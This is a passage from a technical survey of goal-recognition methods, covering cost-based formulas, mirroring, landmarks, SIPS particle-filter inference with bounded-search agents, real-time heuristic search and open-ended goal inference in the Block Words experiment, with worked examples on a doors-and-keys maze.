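In Masters and Sardina's example, a traveller crosses an airport terminal several times for a newspaper, the bathroom and coffee. A surveillance system can rank the boarding gates using the traveller's entrance and current location. The same cancellation applies to the benchmark formula and leaves even the probabilities unchanged. In the puzzle, though, the observer needs the whole current state, not just the agent's location.

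The shorter formula makes each inference take less computation but discards evidence. If an agent walks halfway to the red gem and returns to the junction, the observer's beliefs about its goal are the same as before the detour. The formula also makes it practical to compute the costs for every location in advance, which means building a table again. Masters and Sardina recommend this when the entrances and destinations are known.

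Masters and Sardina's *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (2019) addresses a different weakness, overconfidence about the goals of agents that behave oddly. Its formula estimates how far the agent has departed from optimal behaviour and lowers the observer's confidence accordingly.

### Mirroring

Vered and Kaminka (2017), in *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains*, try to skip planning calls while the agent is moving. They work with robots in continuous space, where existing motion planners cannot search for a path that avoids at least one of the observed points. Their approach, called mirroring, works as follows:

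1. The observer computes an ideal path from the start to each goal.
2. When a new observation arrives, it checks which goal's current path passes closest to it. If that is still the leading goal, the observer keeps its old paths and trims off the parts the agent has passed.
3. Otherwise, it plans a new path from the agent's position to each goal. It first drops any goal for which the agent's movement departs from the expected path by more than a set angle, 120 degrees in the experiments.
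4. It joins the observed path to each remaining path and scores the goal by dividing the cost of the ideal path by the cost of the joined one. A score of 1 means no detour.

Using a ratio penalises a detour less when the goal is farther away. One wasted step lowers the score to 0.75 for a goal three steps away, but only to 0.97 for a goal 30 steps away. An agent that wastes steps therefore looks more likely to be heading for a distant goal. The benchmark formula penalises a wasted step equally for both goals.

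Vered and Kaminka tested the method on 220 paths between points in a three-dimensional environment. Replanning after every observation took 265 planner calls on average and ranked the true goal first 20 per cent of the time. With both shortcuts, the calls fell to 91 and the success rate doubled to 40 per cent. Planning less improved the results because each call had only a second to run, and the poor paths it found to unlikely goals added noise to the ranking. Some replanning was still necessary, since an observer that never replanned ranked the true goal first less than 10 per cent of the time, about as often as a random guess among ten goals.

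The shortcuts helped less when the researchers added nine goals close to existing ones. The calls fell from 517 to 287, and the success rate rose only from 20 to 26 per cent. Dropping goals is also risky, because the algorithm never restores them. If an agent turns away from its goal by mistake and later comes back, the observer may already have eliminated it.

In a simulated football task, a robot had to infer where its teammate was going and take up a matching position. In all 12 combinations of starting point and goal, it arrived sooner than a robot that waited for the teammate to finish and later than one that knew the goal in advance.

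### Recognising goals without a planner

Some methods don't run the planner once the agent starts to move. *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space* (2023) notes that, with a realistic model of a robot's motion, scoring one observation against one goal can take many minutes. Its method computes a trajectory for each goal beforehand and then measures how far the robot is from each one.

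Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi use landmarks, which are conditions that every successful plan for a goal must meet at some point. The observer extracts the landmarks for each goal once and compares them with what the agent has done. Masters and Sardina describe a later method that combines landmarks with mirroring and scores each goal by the fraction of its landmarks that the agent has achieved. According to *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020), the combination improved both speed and accuracy.

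In the puzzle, counting landmarks favours the blue gem, as most people would. Every plan for the blue gem must open B1 and no plan for the red gem needs to, so opening B1 counts toward blue. This works because the observer does not check whether the agent can still reach the blue gem. An observer who also removes goals that have become impossible, as some landmark methods do, would rule out blue again.

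### Using goal recognition to guide a planner

Rosa, Honorio and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Goal Recognition*, reverse the connection by using goal recognition to guide a planner's search. During a search, a planner has many partial plans and must choose which to extend. Their method treats each partial plan as an observed agent's behaviour and assesses how strongly it suggests that the agent is pursuing the goal.

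Their theory begins with a resource-bounded observer that knows only a sample of the possible complete trajectories. The observer can score a partial plan by the share of sampled successful plans that begin with it. This share never rises as the partial plan grows, so the search keeps returning to shorter alternatives, much as A* does. Another score is the share of sampled trajectories beginning with the partial plan that reach the goal. At least one extension always scores at least as high as the partial plan itself, so the search keeps extending the current plan.

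A real planner has no such sample, so Rosa and colleagues generate 100 simplified plans in which actions never undo anything. From these they estimate how likely each fact is to become true on the way to the goal, and they score a partial plan by the facts it has achieved. They used the scores to break ties in an existing planner that had solved 1,510 of 1,831 benchmark problems. It then solved 1,560 with the first score and 1,556 with the second, but its plans were often longer. Their best combined planner solved 1,655, while the best existing planner they tested solved 1,641.

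In these simplified plans, a key remains available after the agent has used it. A simplified plan for the blue gem can therefore go through B1 and B2 without visiting the store room, which makes opening B1 look like progress. A planner that follows this guidance may first consider opening B1, find that it would have no key for B2, and then consider A. An agent that has to act before its search reaches A will open B1.

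## Simulating an agent that plans under a search budget

If the agent opened B1 because it stopped searching too soon, it made a planning mistake. An observer can recognise this mistake only if its model of the agent includes the search. SIPS, a 2020 algorithm by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, simulates many agents with limited search budgets alongside the real one. It infers the goal by favouring the simulated agents whose movements match the real agent's.

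### How the simulated agent plans

At each step, the agent checks whether its plan covers the current state. If it does, the agent takes the planned action. It plans again only if the plan has run out or if it reaches a state the plan does not cover, perhaps because an action had a random outcome. It then adds the new plan to the end of the old one.

Before each search, the agent draws its search budget η from a negative binomial distribution with parameters r and q. After examining each state, the agent carries on with probability q and otherwise considers giving up. It stops the r-th time it considers this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mostly set r to 2 and q to 0.95, so the probability of a budget of n states is

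P(η = n) = (n + 1) × 0.05² × 0.95ⁿ

The mean budget is 2 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 38 states. The most likely budgets are 18 and 19, about 10 per cent are below ten, and about 3 per cent are above 100. The researchers chose this shape because very long plans take a lot of effort to form and very short ones are not much help.

The search itself is a randomised version of A*, which always examines the state with the lowest score f = c + h next. Here c is the cost so far and h is the heuristic's estimate of the rest. The simulated agent picks the next state at random, with probability

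P(examine s) ∝ exp(−f(s) / γ)

This is Boltzmann choice again, applied to which state the agent considers next instead of which action it takes. The parameter γ controls how noisy the search is. At the usual setting of 0.1, a state that scores one step worse than another is about 22,000 times less likely to be considered next. In a maze where every cost is a whole number of steps, the randomness mostly just breaks ties.

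The search ends when it reaches the goal or uses up its budget, and the agent then follows the path to the last state examined. The budget limits the number of states examined rather than the length of the plan, so an agent can examine 38 states and end up with a plan of four steps.

Some earlier models of short-sighted agents ignore all rewards beyond a fixed number of steps. Looking three steps ahead from the junction, such an agent would see no reward on the way to the blue gem and have no reason to prefer any action. The heuristic in the 2020 model guides the agent even when its search can't reach the goal. The agent can therefore go wrong either by searching too little or by following a misleading heuristic.

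### A search from the junction

Suppose the agent wants the blue gem and its heuristic is walking distance, ignoring doors. The gem is only two steps from the junction by that measure.

| State | Steps so far (c) | Estimated steps left (h) | Score (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the junction | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A open, still at the junction | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B1 open, still at the junction | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Through B1, facing B2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
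| One step toward red | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| In the store room | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Back at the junction with two keys | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| At the blue gem | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Opening A and opening B1 have the same score, because each takes a step and leaves the agent where it was. Going through B1 then brings the agent closer to the gem, while entering the store room takes it farther away.

With a budget of four, the agent almost always examines the first four states in the table. Three times in four, it examines "through B1" last and plans to open B1 and step through, which would leave it facing B2 without a key. Otherwise it examines "A open" last and opens A.

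A slightly larger budget may not help. With a budget of five, the search's last state is almost always the first step toward red, so an agent that wants the blue gem starts in the wrong direction and has to replan from there. With a budget of around 20 states, the search reaches the blue gem and the agent has the full eight-step plan. A little over a quarter of budgets are too small for this. Averaged over all budgets, an agent that wants blue opens B1 under its first plan about 5 per cent of the time.

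An agent that wants the red gem almost never opens a door. Each step toward the gem keeps the score at 3, while opening a door raises it to 4, so the search, which favours lower scores, goes straight to the gem.

### The joint distribution

The full model assigns a probability to everything that happens, including the parts the observer cannot see. Let pₜ, aₜ and sₜ be the plan, action and state at step t, and oₜ what the observer sees. Then

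P(g, plans, actions, states, observations) = P(g) × ∏ P(pₜ | sₜ, pₜ₋₁, g) × P(aₜ | sₜ, pₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × P(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁)

The plan factor follows the prior. It covers the random budget and search, and equals 1 when the agent continues with its old plan. The action factor is 1 for the planned action and 0 for any other. The last two factors are the transition rule and the observation noise, which allows the observer to misperceive the state.

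To find the exact probability of a goal, the observer would have to sum this product over every possible sequence of plans, actions and states. That is intractable, but for a single action at the junction the sum reduces to one likelihood for each goal.

### What the model implies about door B1

The puzzle is small enough for most agents to solve, but in a maze with more corridors, a search would take longer to find the spare keys. Suppose the search must examine 47 states to discover that opening B1 first leads to a dead end. About 70 per cent of budgets are smaller than that. If every agent with too small a budget opens B1, the probability of the observed action is 0.70 when the goal is blue.

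Under red, the model gives a probability close to zero, but a cautious observer would allow for slips. Alanqary and colleagues added them to the model, and people's judgements in the maze fitted best when the agent took a random unplanned action 5 per cent of the time. An agent heading for red has two other actions at the junction, so it would open B1 by accident 2.5 per cent of the time. With a rounder figure of 0.02 and equal priors,

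P(blue | opens B1) = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.02) ≈ 97 per cent

Full policy computation gave blue 16 per cent. The new answer barely depends on the 70 per cent.

| Probability of opening B1 if blue | Probability of blue |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 97% |
| 0.30 | 94% |
| 0.10 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 71% |
| 0.02 | 50% |

Blue is well ahead even with the 5 per cent from the small puzzle. The last row describes agents that never plan badly and open B1 only by accident, whichever gem they want. Blue leads whenever short-sighted planning makes the mistake more common than it is among those agents. How common it is depends on the heuristic, because one that accounted for locked doors might send even an agent with a small search budget to A.

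The low probability of a slip matters as much as the search budget. Full policy computation put the probability of opening B1 at 0.053 under blue and 0.286 under red. Raising only the blue figure to 0.70 makes blue 71 per cent likely, and lowering only the red figure to 0.02 makes it 73 per cent likely. The observer reaches 97 per cent by assuming both that agents often plan badly and that they rarely depart from their plans.

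### Following the agent with particles

SIPS approximates the sum over plans by sampling. Each particle is one hypothesis about the agent's goal and current plan, with a weight that reflects how well it fits the observations. The algorithm, a form of sequential Monte Carlo, works as follows:

1. **Start.** The observer draws a goal for each particle from the prior and gives it an empty plan and a weight of 1. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used ten particles per candidate goal in their main tests.
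2. **Extend.** When a new observation arrives, each particle moves to the state its last action leads to. If its plan has run out, the observer runs a new search for that particle. It then takes the next action from the plan.
3. **Weight.** The observer multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the observation given the particle's state.
4. **Resample.** If a few particles come to hold most of the weight, the observer draws a new set from the old one in proportion to weight. Heavy particles multiply and light ones disappear.
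5. **Rejuvenate.** After resampling, the observer proposes changes to the particles' goals and plans, so that they are not all copies of a few survivors.

At any point, the probability of a goal is its particles' share of the total weight.

SIPS resamples when the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², falls below a quarter of the number of particles. The effective sample size equals the number of particles if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single particle has all the weight.

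Most steps take little computation because a particle needs a search only when its plan runs out. With three gems and ten particles for each, the first round takes 30 searches. At an average budget of 38 states per search, these cover at most about 1,140 states. A full policy in Doors, Keys & Gems has to cover roughly 100,000. If partial plans last six steps on average, only about five of the 30 particles will need a search at each later step, and the others will take the next action from their plans.

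This saving comes from assuming that the agent also plans as it goes. If the agent had worked out a complete plan before moving, each particle would need a complete plan too. The budget also limits computation when the agent moves away from most of the candidate goals, whereas plan recognition as planning then has to find longer and longer plans. But SIPS needs particles for every goal, and in this version each particle runs its own searches.

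### How good hypotheses get lost

Each particle follows its own plan, so in a deterministic maze its path is fixed until its next search, whatever the real agent does. The model assumes that agents always do what they planned. If the agent turns left where the particle turns right, the model must treat the mismatch as an error in observing the agent's position rather than a slip by the agent, so the particle's score depends only on how probable that error is under the observation noise.

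Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assumed normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 squares on each coordinate of the agent's position. They also assumed a 5 per cent chance of misperceiving any true-or-false fact. Being one square off along one coordinate multiplies a particle's weight by

exp(−1² / (2 × 0.25²)) = e⁻⁸

or about 1/3,000, relative to a perfect match. Getting one fact wrong multiplies it by 0.05/0.95, or 1/19.

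These penalties can eliminate a particle that has the right goal. Suppose the agent crosses an open room toward a gem in the opposite corner. It can go up first or right first, and the routes are equally short. If the agent goes up and the particle goes right, both coordinates are off by one after a single step, and the particle's weight falls by a factor of about nine million, so the next resampling will almost certainly remove it.

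Unlikely mistakes are especially easy to miss. In the small puzzle, an agent that wants blue opens B1 only about 5 per cent of the time. The chance that no blue particle opens B1 is 60 per cent with ten blue particles and still 21 per cent with 30.

If no particle has opened B1, the observer ranks the goals by how closely the particles' states resemble the observed one. Suppose the state records the doors and the agent's key as true-or-false facts. A blue particle that opened A instead has both doors wrong, which reduces its weight by a factor of 361. A red particle that took a step has B1 and the key wrong and is also one square off, which reduces its weight by a factor of about a million. Blue therefore ranks higher, but only because opening the wrong door looks more like opening B1 than walking does, which is a poor reason to favour that goal.

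Resampling makes these losses permanent. *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) explains that a basic particle filter never changes its particles' fixed parameters, so the variety of values must collapse. *Statistical modelling of individual animal movement* (2016) contrasts fixed parameters with changing quantities such as an animal's position, which regain variety at every step because the model moves the particles differently. Each resampling leaves fewer of a fixed parameter's original values. The goal in SIPS is a fixed parameter, so once no particle has blue as its goal, the observer cannot return to blue, even if the agent walks straight to the blue gem.

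### Bringing lost goals back

Rejuvenation is meant to prevent this. *Effect Handlers for Programmable Inference* (2023) describes the general method, the resample-move particle filter, which dates from 2001. After resampling, the observer changes the particles using Metropolis–Hastings, which proposes a change and accepts it with a probability chosen to preserve the correct posterior. SIPS uses two kinds of proposal.

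The first changes the goal. The observer proposes a new goal, favouring those that the heuristic puts close to the agent's latest position, and simulates an agent pursuing that goal from the beginning. It accepts the new particle with probability

min(1, [Q(g) / Q(g′)] × [P(o | s′) / P(o | s)])

where g and s are the old goal and path, g′ and s′ are the new ones, and Q(g) is the probability of proposing goal g. The first ratio corrects for the preference for nearby goals. The second compares how well the two paths fit the observations. If the old path was one square off at one step and the new path matches throughout, this second ratio is about 3,000, and the observer will almost certainly accept the change.

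The second kind of proposal keeps the goal and changes the plan. The observer picks a time close to when the particle's path diverged from the agent's, keeps the plan up to that time, and proposes new plans from there that are more likely to match the agent's observed path. A particle that took the wrong route across the room can then return to the agent's path.

At door B1, the goal proposal helps because the heuristic ignores doors. The heuristic places the blue gem two steps away and the red gem three, so the observer tends to propose blue even though the agent can no longer reach it. But the simulated agent must then reproduce the observed path from the beginning, and a single attempt is less likely to succeed the longer the path is. The second kind of proposal avoids this problem but cannot restore a missing goal, so the two work best together. *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation*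 cautions that such moves reduce the loss of variety in fixed parameters but do not eliminate it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that rejuvenation is hard to tune and can slow the algorithm down, since new plans require new searches. They consider it necessary for agents that fail or behave very inefficiently, and used it in their demonstrations on such agents. In those demonstrations they used 30 particles per goal, and a quarter of the rejuvenation proposals changed the goal. They left rejuvenation out of their main measurements of speed and accuracy, so the version of SIPS they measured as fast is not the one that identified goals from failed plans.

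Alanqary and colleagues used more particles, 100 per goal, and averaged ten runs of the algorithm. Allowing for slips also makes the model less brittle, since an unplanned action no longer has to be explained as an error of perception. But a particle still has to sample the same slip the agent made, which may take many particles if the slip is rare.

### Is randomised A* a good model of limited planning?

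In the conference reviews of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' paper, one reviewer asked why the simulated agent should stop planning after a certain number of failures, and pointed out that a suitable shape is not enough to justify a distribution. The reviewer also found randomised A* an odd model of limited planning. A planner short of time should find an imperfect plan sooner, but randomising A* does not obviously achieve this, and the reviewer suspected that the search might loop forever. Other versions of A* already existed for planners with limited resources.

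The researchers replied that the distribution represents someone who becomes more likely to give up the longer they plan but has some persistence. Randomising the search represents someone who does not always consider the most promising option next. They added that the search would eventually examine every state and correct its costs, and that earlier work had modified A* in similar ways. The reviewer accepted the response.

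The reply answers the concern about endless loops, though the budget would stop the search anyway. It is less convincing about realism, because at the usual noise setting the agent almost always examines the most promising option next, unless several are tied. Its odder behaviour comes from following the path to the last state it examined. In the puzzle, this rule sends an agent with a budget of five toward the red gem when its goal is the blue one, even though it has already examined a state closer to the blue gem. Following the path to the state with the lowest estimated distance to the goal would avoid this.

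A second reviewer noted that a planner might have limited memory as well as limited time. The simulated agent has a budget for examining states but remembers every option it has yet to explore, whereas someone solving a maze in their head might well forget about an unexplored door.

A third observed that good behaviour doesn't always require much planning. An agent with accurate estimates of the value of each state can act optimally by looking one step ahead. The researchers agreed that this describes well-practised people, but thought explicit planning was a better model for unfamiliar tasks where rewards are rare. On this view, a stored policy is a better model of a commuter's walk to the station than a budgeted search is.

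Human judgements give only slight guidance on the right settings. When Alanqary and colleagues fitted the model to people's goal inferences in the maze, the best settings were r = 2, q = 0.9 and γ = 0.5. With these, the average budget is 18 states and the search is noisy: a state that scores one step worse is about seven times less likely to come next. In the block-stacking game, the best budget was the same, but the best γ was 0.02, which makes the search almost deterministic. The researchers tried only two values of each parameter, so the fits do not show that people expect others to examine about 18 states.

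### What the observer needs to know already

SIPS relies on a heuristic that leads the agent in roughly the right direction. In grid worlds, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mostly used Manhattan distance, which adds the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal and ignores walls. For stacking blocks and attacking servers, they used a heuristic that estimates the cost of each part of the goal separately, as if no action ever undid another, and adds the results. If the heuristic says little about which states are promising, short searches end almost anywhere and the agent's actions reveal little about its goal. The observer also has to assume a particular heuristic for the agent, just as it has to assume a planner. (A later section covers what happens when these assumptions are wrong.)

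SIPS also assumes that the observer and the agent share a correct model of the environment. An agent might open B1 because it mistakenly believes there is a spare key on the other side. SIPS would attribute this action to a short search, because it simulates only agents that know where the keys are.

Every action in the experiments had only one possible outcome. The framework allows random outcomes, but each particle would then have to simulate those outcomes as well as the agent's planning. In golf, a particle with the right goal and the right plan could still lose most of its weight because its simulated ball landed in a different place, a problem that full policy computation avoids.

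Finally, the observer chooses from a fixed list of goals, which had three to 20 entries in the 2020 experiments. Zhi-Xuan's 2025 thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, reports that SIPS now handles hundreds. The model also treats each goal as final, so if an agent fetches a key to lend it to someone else, the observer can infer that goal only if it is already on the list.

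## Reusing search between steps and handling hundreds of goals

The 2020 version of SIPS starts a new, random search whenever a particle's plan runs out, so the observer needs many particles and can lose good ones. In later versions, the simulated agent keeps its estimates of the distance to the goal and improves them with a short search every step or two. This search is deterministic, and the randomness is again in the choice of action.

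### Improving the estimates as the agent moves

The technique, called real-time heuristic search, was developed for agents that must move before they have finished planning. Korf (1987) pointed out in *Real-Time Heuristic Search* that ordinary heuristic search cannot commit to a first move until it has found a complete solution. That is too late in a video game, where planning time is short. Bulitko and Bulitko (2009) report in *On Backtracking in Real-time Heuristic Search* that the games company BioWare allowed one to three milliseconds to plan routes for all its moving characters.

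In the simplest form of Korf's 1990 algorithm, Learning Real-Time A*, the agent looks only at the states one step away. For each, it adds the cost of the step to the estimated distance from there to the goal, and it moves to the state with the lowest total. If that total is higher than the estimate for the state it is leaving, it raises that estimate to match. An agent stuck in a cul-de-sac keeps raising the estimates there until the way out looks better. Real-time dynamic programming, which Michini used in place of a full solution, is a related method that Barto, Bradtke and Singh published in 1995.

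Later algorithms look further ahead and update every state they examine. Koenig and Likhachev (2006), in *Real-Time Adaptive A*, run an A* search from the agent's current state until it reaches a limit. Let f be the A* score of the state that the search would have examined next. Each examined state s then gets a new estimate:

h(s) = f − c(s)

where c(s) is the cost of reaching s from the current state. If the heuristic never overestimates, the whole journey must cost at least f, so an agent that has spent c(s) of it must have at least f − c(s) left.

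Suppose the agent at the junction wants the blue gem, its heuristic ignores doors, and it can examine four states. The next state in line is one step toward the red gem and has a score of 4.

| State | Steps from junction | Old estimate | New estimate | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the junction | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| A open, still at the junction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| B1 open, still at the junction | 1 | 2 | 3 | No route |
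| Through B1, facing B2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | No route |
| One step toward red (not examined) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The new estimates are still too low, but the next search starts from them instead of from the original heuristic. A slower rule finds the shortest path from each state out of the examined region and adds the estimate at the exit. It gives 4 for each of the three states at the junction and 5 for the one facing B2. JuliaPlanners' *SymbolicPlanners.jl* (2023), a release of the planning library that SIPS uses, switched to Koenig and Likhachev's rule. The documentation now describes both rules and lists the slower one as the default.

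Koenig and Likhachev proved that the estimates never fall and never exceed the true distance, and that the agent always reaches its goal. The last proof assumes that the goal is reachable from every state, which is false once the agent has opened B1.

They also measured how much planning is worthwhile, using 2,500 random mazes of 151 by 151 squares in which the agent discovered the walls as it moved. The agent took about 248,500 moves on average when it examined one state per search, about 33,900 when it examined up to 17, and 5,700 with no limit. Total search time was lowest with a limit of 17, at 22 milliseconds, compared with 226 for the agent with no limit. An agent that ran a fresh A* search each time, without keeping its estimates, needed 544 milliseconds to find routes of about the same length.

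### A likelihood for every action

In the 2024 version of SIPS, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate the probability of each action:

P(a | s, g) = exp(−β Q̂(s, a)) / Σ exp(−β Q̂(s, a′))

Here Q̂(s, a) is the estimated cost of the lowest-cost path to goal g that starts with action a. The agent again follows a Boltzmann choice rule, with a minus sign because lower costs are better. Since the search is deterministic, an agent with a given goal has only one possible set of estimates at each step. The sum over possible plans therefore has a single term, and the likelihood is the product of the action probabilities.

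The observer needs only one simulated agent per goal. When two routes are equally short, the formula gives both first moves the same probability, so the right goal no longer loses weight when its particle takes the other route. The formula also gives a rare mistake its small probability directly, so no particle has to make the same mistake.

But an agent only has to know which action is best, while an observer inferring its goal also needs to know how bad the other actions are. Suppose one search from the junction runs until it finds the eight-step plan for the blue gem. Koenig and Likhachev's rule then gives "B1 open" an estimate of 7, the same as "A open", although the gem can't be reached from that state. When the 2024 model uses A*, it avoids this problem by searching from each state the agent could move to next.

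The new model may no longer be able to explain a planning mistake. The table shows the estimated costs for an agent that wants the blue gem. The middle row uses the slower update rule. β is 1, the value that best fitted people's judgements in the 2024 experiment, and the priors are equal. An agent that wants red opens B1 with probability 0.21 in every row.

| Search so far | Open A | Open B1 | Step toward red | Probability of B1 if blue | Probability of blue after B1 |
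|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.42 | 67% |
| Four states | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.21 | 50% |
| Complete | 8 | No plan | 10 | 0 | 0% |

Opening B1 is evidence for blue only if the search is too short to show that opening it is a mistake. With a complete search, the observer rules blue out, as it does in plan recognition as planning. The 2020 model avoids ruling blue out because its budgets are random, so some of its simulated agents overlook the second door even if most of them find the spare keys. In the 2024 model, every agent with the same goal has the same budget and makes the same misjudgements. The budget in the 2024 experiment was 100 states, which is more than enough to solve this puzzle but might not be enough for a large maze.

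The formula has since been used for more than inferring goals. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) adds language to the same architecture. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula with an A* planner to predict when people would find it worthwhile to watch another player in a treasure hunt. The model's predictions of how long people would watch correlated with their behaviour at 0.83, slightly above the 0.80 correlation between two halves of the participants.

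### When the number of goals becomes the problem

The cost of the new method is easy to work out. Simulating one agent for one step means examining at most B states, where B is the search budget. Over T steps that makes BT states, and the observer must repeat the simulation for each of G goals. The total is

O(GBT)

so the computation grows in proportion to each of the three quantities. The size of the state space does not appear, although a larger one may require a larger budget for the estimates to be any good. With three gems, a budget of 100 and 20 steps, the observer examines at most 6,000 states.

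But there can be hundreds of goals. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' example of spelling words with lettered blocks, 9 to 11 blocks can make about 150 to 800 English words. For 807 words, the same calculation gives 1.6 million states.

One way to reduce this is to eliminate many hypotheses at once. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so with branch-and-bound, which discards a group of hypotheses if even an optimistic score for the group cannot beat the best score found so far. It therefore returns the same top results as an exhaustive search. Open-ended SIPS, the 2024 algorithm, instead considers only goals suggested by the agent's actions so far.

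### Guessing goals and then checking them

A person watching someone stack the letters "ink" might think of "pink" without running through the dictionary. Open-ended SIPS imitates this with a proposal, a low-compute procedure for guessing goals from subgoals the agent has already achieved. For words, the proposal uses a simple statistical model of which letters tend to occur together.

The proposal first tries to complete a word from the tower the agent has just added to. If that tower doesn't look much like part of a word, it checks whether the agent moved the last block to reach one underneath, and tries to form a word with the lower block. If neither works, it picks a tower at random, favouring those that look like parts of words.

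At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It proposes N new goals and simulates an agent pursuing each of them from the beginning.
2. It gives each new goal a weight equal to its prior probability times the likelihood of the actions so far, divided by the probability of proposing it.
3. It updates the simulated agents for the goals it already had and multiplies their weights by the probability of the latest action.
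4. It resamples the whole collection down to N particles and merges any duplicates.

The division in the second step keeps the algorithm from favouring words just because the proposal generates them often. If the proposal generates a word 20 per cent of the time but the word's prior probability is 2 per cent, the algorithm multiplies the word's likelihood by 0.1.

The likelihood then filters out guesses that don't fit the agent's actions. For example, "pink" is a natural way to complete "ink", but if the agent puts T on top of P, it would have to take the T off again to spell "pink". If this adds two actions and β is 1, then an agent spelling "pink" would be about one-seventh as likely to make this move as the best one.

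With two particles, a budget of 100 and 20 steps, the algorithm examines at most about 46,000 states. Most of these come from simulating new goals from the beginning, so in the worst case the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of steps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that reusing earlier calculations keeps it closer to proportional to the number of steps in practice.

The method depends on a good proposal. Letter statistics work for words but would not help guess what someone is doing in a kitchen. The 2024 paper suggests extracting similar statistics from language models. Zhi-Xuan's (2025) grant proposal, *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence*, lists a paper on open-ended goal inference across different domains as a first-year milestone.

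### The Block Words experiment

To compare the algorithm with people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked 100 participants to guess words from animations of someone stacking blocks. Each participant saw eight of the 16 scenarios. The word could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities. Participants could add or remove guesses whenever the animation paused, and a correct answer earned less if they had listed more guesses.

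In some scenarios, the word was easy to guess from the letters alone. In others, the obvious guess did not explain the actions, the first few moves were misleading, or the word was long or uncommon.

The researchers compared open-ended SIPS with exact inference over every possible word and with the proposal on its own. They used intersection over union to measure how closely each method matched people's guesses. This measure is 1 when two sets of probabilities are identical, 0 when they have no word in common, and a third when they share half their probability.

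Open-ended SIPS scored between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on the number of particles. Exact inference scored 0.31, and the proposal alone scored 0.30 to 0.32. Comparing one half of the participants with the other gave 0.44, so even the best model matched people less closely than they matched each other.

The differences between the models are small, and the researchers tuned the settings to the same human judgements. They chose the planning settings using exact inference, then also tuned open-ended SIPS's proposal and number of particles. The individual scenarios are more persuasive. When the obvious guesses didn't explain the actions, both people and open-ended SIPS were considerably more accurate than the proposal alone, which suggests that people were checking their guesses against the agent's actions. When the word was "chump", most people didn't think of it until the last step, and open-ended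 SIPS with two particles didn't generate it until then either. Exact inference gave it a significant probability two actions earlier because it included every word from the start.

Larger search budgets fitted people's guesses better. The researchers tried budgets from 5 to 500 states and settled on 100 to keep the running time reasonable. In the maze experiment by Alanqary and colleagues, the best-fitting budget averaged only 18 states, but that budget determined how often the simulated agent planned badly, whereas here it mainly determines how accurately the observer estimates costs. Block Words also has no dead ends, since the agent can always restack the blocks, so a short-sighted plan does less damage.

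A* matched people's inferences slightly less well than breadth-first search, which examines the nearest states first and ignores the heuristic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people may not simulate the details of someone else's search when there are many possible goals. Inaccurate cost estimates in A* may also have contributed. Kiesel, Burns and Ruml (2015) show in *Achieving Goals Quickly Using Real-time Search* that a short A* search can choose poor actions when its heuristic is too optimistic. These estimates are probably not the main reason, though, because A* also produced the most accurate inferences when the simulated agent replanned at every step.

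### How fast the current version runs

The 2024 paper reports running times on a laptop. Accuracy here is the average probability the method gave the true word, and the last column shows how much that probability varied between runs.

| Method | Particles | Seconds per action | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, breadth-first | None | 7.31 | 0.153 | 0 |
| Exact inference, A* | None | 37.95 | 0.186 | 0 |
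| Open-ended SIPS, breadth-first | 2 | 0.08 | 0.177 | 0.218 |
| Open-ended SIPS, breadth-first | 20 | 0.44 | 0.173 | 0.069 |
| Open-ended SIPS, A* | 20 | 2.14 | 0.204 | 0.080 |
| Proposal only | 2 | 0.0004 | 0.145 | 0.171 |

In its fastest setting, open-ended SIPS was about 90 times faster than exact inference and slightly more accurate on average. Exact inference can be less accurate because it is exact only for the prior and agent model it assumes. With two particles, however, the standard deviation is larger than the average, so a single run can easily miss the true word. A robot that had to act on one run would do better with 20 particles, which still take less than half a second per action.

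Zhi-Xuan, in *Research Statement*, gives the figure of 0.08 seconds per action and describes the algorithm as matching the accuracy of exact inference over as many as 800 goals. The same document puts the speed of SIPS at 10 to 75 actions per second on a single CPU. The upper figure corresponds to 13.3 milliseconds per step in a gem maze. Zhi-Xuan's 2025 MIT thesis describes the speed as "faster-than-real-time". All these figures come from the algorithm's main developer. (The next section covers the 2020 benchmark.)

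*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) acknowledges that the approach needs less data than learning from examples, but objects that it requires intensive computation while the agent is acting, as well as priors that people have to specify. The first objection is weaker against a method that takes a fraction of a second per action, but the second still applies, since someone must supply the prior, the rules of the environment and a useful heuristic.

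### Inferring goals from continuous movement

A person reaching for a cup moves continuously rather than in discrete steps. *Bayesian Inverse Motion Planning for Online Goal Inference in Continuous Domains* (Zhi-Xuan, Kondic and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to smooth paths through a space with obstacles. A path gets a higher penalty if it is jerky or passes too close to an obstacle, and, as in the maximum-entropy approach, it is less probable the higher its penalty.

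An exact calculation is intractable in continuous space, so the observer estimates the probability by sampling. Each particle holds a goal and a complete path to it, including the part the agent has not yet travelled. When a new observation arrives, the observer shifts each path toward it, updates the particles' weights, and adjusts the paths again to keep their costs low. The simulated agent plans all the way to the goal, so the model does not limit how much the agent searches.

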